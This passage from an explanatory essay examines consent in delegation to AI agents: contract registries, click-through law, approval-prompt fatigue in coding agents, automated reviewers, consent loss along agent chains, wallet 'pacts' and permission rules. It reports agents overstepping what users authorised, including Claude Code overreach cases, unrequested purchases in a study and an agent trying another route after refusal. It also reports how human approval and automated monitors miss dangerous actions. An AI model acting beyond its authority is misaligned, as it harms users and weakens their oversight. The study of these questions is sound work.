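5. The system records the result, and the company behind an agent can revoke its authority.

In this design, the companies accept the terms beforehand, rather than A or B, and the software then applies those terms thousands of times without a person having to sign again. The contract settles who is bound and on what terms, which section 14 of the American statute leaves open. For example, B's company could promise in the contract to refund a booking with the wrong dates.

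The interlock can enforce only what the contract contains. If the terms specify $700 but not the conference dates, B's payment for the wrong week will pass the check. Ana would then need a refund clause that covered her and not only A's company.

The limits that Blycha and colleagues list for their design include drafting, agents outside the system, and liability that the general law imposes regardless of the contract. The benefit to an economy depends on how many participants register. A's company would get little from the registry if most hotel agents stayed out of it, so Blycha and colleagues want governments to create it by extending their existing laws on digital identity. They also don't want AI developers to run it, because it would govern those developers' own products.

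Simulations now running on a supercomputer compare agents that use parts of AULA with agents under existing controls, but the results have not yet been published. Simulations can show whether the interlock blocks forbidden payments, but they are less likely to show whether hotel companies would sign a contract that makes them pay for their agents' mistakes.

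## Approval prompts and click-through terms: when consent is only a formality

An employee of B's company might tick a box on a website to agree that the company will pay for B's mistakes, and Ana might approve A's spending the same way. The tick records a name and a time, but people often tick boxes without reading the text beside them. Whether that matters depends on what the tick was meant to achieve.

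### Fuller's three functions

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *Consideration and Form* (1941), explained why the law sometimes requires a seal, a signature or a witness even when two people have plainly agreed. A formality provides evidence of the agreement if they later quarrel, makes them pause before they commit themselves, and gives them a recognised way to show that they mean to be legally bound. Fuller called this last function "channeling".

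Tom's notarised signature in New York does all three. The notary's certificate identifies him, the appointment gives him time to reconsider, and using a notary shows that he means the document to have legal effect. A tick on Ana's phone can provide good evidence, and a clear label can show that it has legal effect. But ticking a box takes half a second, so it does little to make her pause.

This weakness matters more for some kinds of consent than for others. A permission prompt is meant to protect Ana, so it fails if she approves by reflex. An acceptance by B's company is meant to protect the company's customers, and even a careless one can bind the company to pay a refund, though it gives no evidence of whether B can do the job.

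### Terms that nobody reads

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch measured how carefully people read online terms. They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read.

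All the students saw NameDrop's terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and demanded the user's first-born child as payment. Some 93 per cent of the students agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed these clauses. Students joining a free network may read less carefully than someone signing a lease, but other people could read for several times as long and still miss most of the text.

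American courts don't usually ask whether the user read the terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), two women entered their details on websites that offered gift cards and free samples. They later sued over unwanted calls and text messages, and the company argued that they had agreed to private arbitration. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied a two-part test. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The company failed both parts because its notice was in tiny grey print and the page didn't tell users that pressing the large "continue" button meant accepting the terms.

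The same court took a strict view again in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), by two votes to one. A customer had bought a trial subscription to gym classes. One screen included a notice that she agreed to the terms by signing up, but its button was labeled "Continue", and the button on a later screen was labeled "Redeem now". The majority found no unambiguous agreement and refused to send her claim to arbitration.

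These rulings protect people from hidden terms and misleading buttons, but offer much less protection to someone who presses a clearly labelled "I agree" without reading. In Fuller's vocabulary, the court insists on evidence and channelling and largely leaves caution to the user. If B's company ticked such a box beneath a marketplace's refund terms, it could hardly refuse to pay on the grounds that nobody there had read them.

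### How often people approve an agent's requests

AI agents ask for permission far more often than websites ask for agreement. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. In a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it put the figure at 97 per cent.

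Most commands in approval prompts are probably harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

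Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its automated reviewer. The testers weren't risking their own files, and might have been more careful if they had been. But they got worse as sessions went on, and low stakes alone don't explain that, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Two other sources show how behaviour changes over longer periods. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study that compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for seven months in 2025 as they repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source software.

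| Behaviour | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Testers refuse a dangerous command | About 17% | About 5%, after 50 or more prompts |
| Users let Claude Code run a whole session without approving each step | About 20% of sessions | Over 40%, after roughly 750 sessions |
| Users interrupt Claude Code while it works | About 5% of steps | About 9% of steps |
| Reviewers approve an AI agent's proposed change | 27.9% of reviews | 42.4% of reviews |
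| Reviewers comment on specific lines of the change | 1.01 comments per review | 0.79 comments per review |

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy from approving to monitoring. Monitoring seems sensible for software, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It would work badly for Ana, who might interrupt A just after it had paid for a non-refundable room.

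The review figures also have two explanations. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, meaning that reviewers stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals. They cite as evidence that, in the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell while approval of the agents' changes rose. But they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved, since the main agents all received updates during 2025. Better code would justify more approvals and need fewer comments.

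Many prompts are also hard to judge even when users read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. One problem was that prompts showed commands instead of their effects. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes even barer prompts, which ask whether to allow an action without giving any context.

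Frequent approval prompts can leave users with less control than occasional ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff using the company's own coding agent had written a rule allowing every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything. In a typical batch of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and an automated reviewer rejected only seven of those. If the reviewer was about right, a person would have had to approve roughly a hundred requests for each one worth refusing.

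People object more often when the question is easier to understand. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans are written in ordinary language and presented before the work starts. Some of the rejections were probably just requests for changes, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

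### Whether signing makes people more honest

A signature might make people more careful than a click. Psychologists once seemed to have good evidence for the related idea that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, 2012) reported a laboratory experiment in which 37 per cent of participants who signed at the top overstated their results, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. In a field study, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more miles, which would normally raise their premiums.

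The finding did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), by Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and all five original authors, reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total, in which the position of the signature made no difference. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted the paper.

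The failed replication compared signing early with signing late, so it doesn't show that signatures are useless. It does remove one argument for asking a delegate to sign before work starts, which is that signing puts people in an honest frame of mind. A signature from B's company has to influence the company through its consequences, such as the $1,500 it would owe for a wrong date.

### Consent that loses detail along a chain

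Even careful consent can gradually lose specificity, validity and fit with the circumstances as it passes from one agent to the next. Haklidir (2026) calls this loss consent chain degradation. The paper, *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, is about robots, whose actions are often impossible to undo.

In the formal statement, the consent in effect after each handover depends on the consent in effect before it, the difference between what one agent meant and what the next understood, and any change in circumstances since the person agreed. More consent is lost as time passes, and when wording is ambiguous or context is missing.

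Haklidir gives the example of a patient who agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse robot passes the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which asks a bedside robot to administer it. To decide whether someone should ask the patient again, the paper scores four risks from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

| Risk | Score | Weight | Contribution |
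|---|---|---|---|
| The action is hard to undo | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Time has passed since the patient agreed | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| The chain is long | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| The consent was ambiguous | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The total of 0.495 exceeds the example's threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215 and goes ahead.

Nobody has tested any of this. Haklidir calls the notation conceptual scaffolding and says the weights and the threshold need empirical work. Their values can change the result, since the medicine's score would have passed with a threshold of 0.5.

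The idea of "effective consent" also confuses what the patient permitted with what the robots treat as permitted. When one robot passes a permission to another, the patient hasn't agreed to anything more, but the robots may act as if they had, and that is the danger. On her trip, Ana never agreed to a room in the wrong week, however B's software interpreted its instructions.

The same loss can occur in software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that summarises the user's task and gives part of the summary to another agent, which then acts with a credential that doesn't identify the user. The action has a valid credential but no clear connection to what the user authorised. Anthropic found a related problem in Claude Code, where an agent that is given work by another agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so every task looks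 fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

Conditions could quickly get lost as a task is handed on. Suppose Ana sets five conditions, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any one handover, independently of the others. Each condition then has about a 73 per cent chance of surviving three handovers, and the chance that all five survive is only about one in five. If the delegate restated the conditions when accepting the task, the delegator would have a chance to notice any that were missing.

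### What makes consent a binding step

Consent has to meet four conditions to work as a real step in a delegation:

- The delegate has no authority before it.
- The person asked can refuse, and refusing changes what happens.
- The terms are specific enough to show what the consent covers.
- The record has consequences, such as releasing money or creating a duty to pay.

A product from Cobo, which offers digital wallets for AI agents, meets most of them. To spend money, an agent submits a "pact" that describes the task, its plan, its spending limits and the events that will end its authority. While the pact is pending, the agent has no access. If the owner approves, the agent receives a key that works only within the pact's limits. The key stops working as soon as the pact ends, whether because the task is complete, the time has run out or the owner has revoked it.

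| Condition | Click-through terms | Prompt for one command | Cobo's pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority beforehand | The user usually has no account before clicking | The command waits | The agent has no access |
| Refusal has an effect | The user goes without the service | The command doesn't run, though the agent may try another way | The agent gets no access |
| Specific terms | Long standard text | An exact command, often with an unclear effect | A task, a plan and limits |
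| Consequences | A court may enforce the terms | The command runs | The key works, within the limits |

The pact has this effect only after the owner pairs the wallet with Cobo's app. Before that, the system processes pacts automatically. The agent still fills in the same fields, but no owner reviews them, so the step is a formality.

Even after pairing, only the owner agrees. If Ana used such a wallet, A could propose a $2,000 budget and would have no money until she approved it, but A's company would still have promised her nothing. The pact makes A's power depend on her consent but does not settle who is responsible for the result. To make the delegation two-sided, the wallet would have to withhold the key until A's company had also signed terms on refunds, which would add little delay if software did the signing.

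Refusal needs more attention than it gets in most designs. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If Ana refuses a non-refundable room at one hotel, it should be clear whether she wants A to try the hotel next door or to stop looking for non-refundable rooms.

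A record can meet all four conditions without showing that the consent was valid, as Pandit and colleagues warned in the context of data protection. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) adds that the person may have had no acceptable options.

### Agreeing once to rules

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to let people approve rules instead of individual actions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that a person or institution has approved in advance. Inside the envelope the agent may act alone, at its edge the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone or do nothing.

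Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must also use the current travel policy and recent fares, and follow the approved procedure. An international flight or a larger increase needs a person's approval.

Armesto and Kolb add that steps that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. Five changes at $200 each would cost $1,000, so the envelope also needs a limit on the total. Their framework is conceptual, and they offer no results from a working system.

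The best available experiment produced discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

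The group that set rules blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group asked to approve each action, an adjusted difference of 20 percentage points. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. For example, nobody had requested a $25 airport lounge pass, but 19 of the 31 rule-setters who were asked about one approved it, compared with 11 of 34 in the other group.

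It isn't clear why people who had set rules became more permissive. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. The groups were not fully randomised because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, and no participant had real money at stake.

The experiment is weaker evidence against envelopes than it first appears, because its rules were coarse. Neither "allow" nor "never" is a good rule for all spending when the agent has to pay for a taxi but shouldn't buy a lounge pass, so "ask" was the reasonable choice. Participants couldn't write the kind of rule that Armesto and Kolb have in mind, such as a price limit for a particular purpose.

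A person or program would still have to apply more precise rules. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

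Rules also go out of date. A limit that Ana set for one conference shouldn't apply to her next holiday, so a rule needs an expiry date, which Cobo's pacts can include. *The Axiom of Consent* notes more generally that a delegation still in place may no longer have the person's consent.

B's company is in a better position than Ana to agree to rules once. It receives similar offers thousands of times, can see which ones went wrong, and can revise its rules before they cost it more money. Ana may go to only two conferences a year. She would probably get more protection from a short plan, shown before A pays, that gives the hotel's name, the dates, the price and whether she can cancel.
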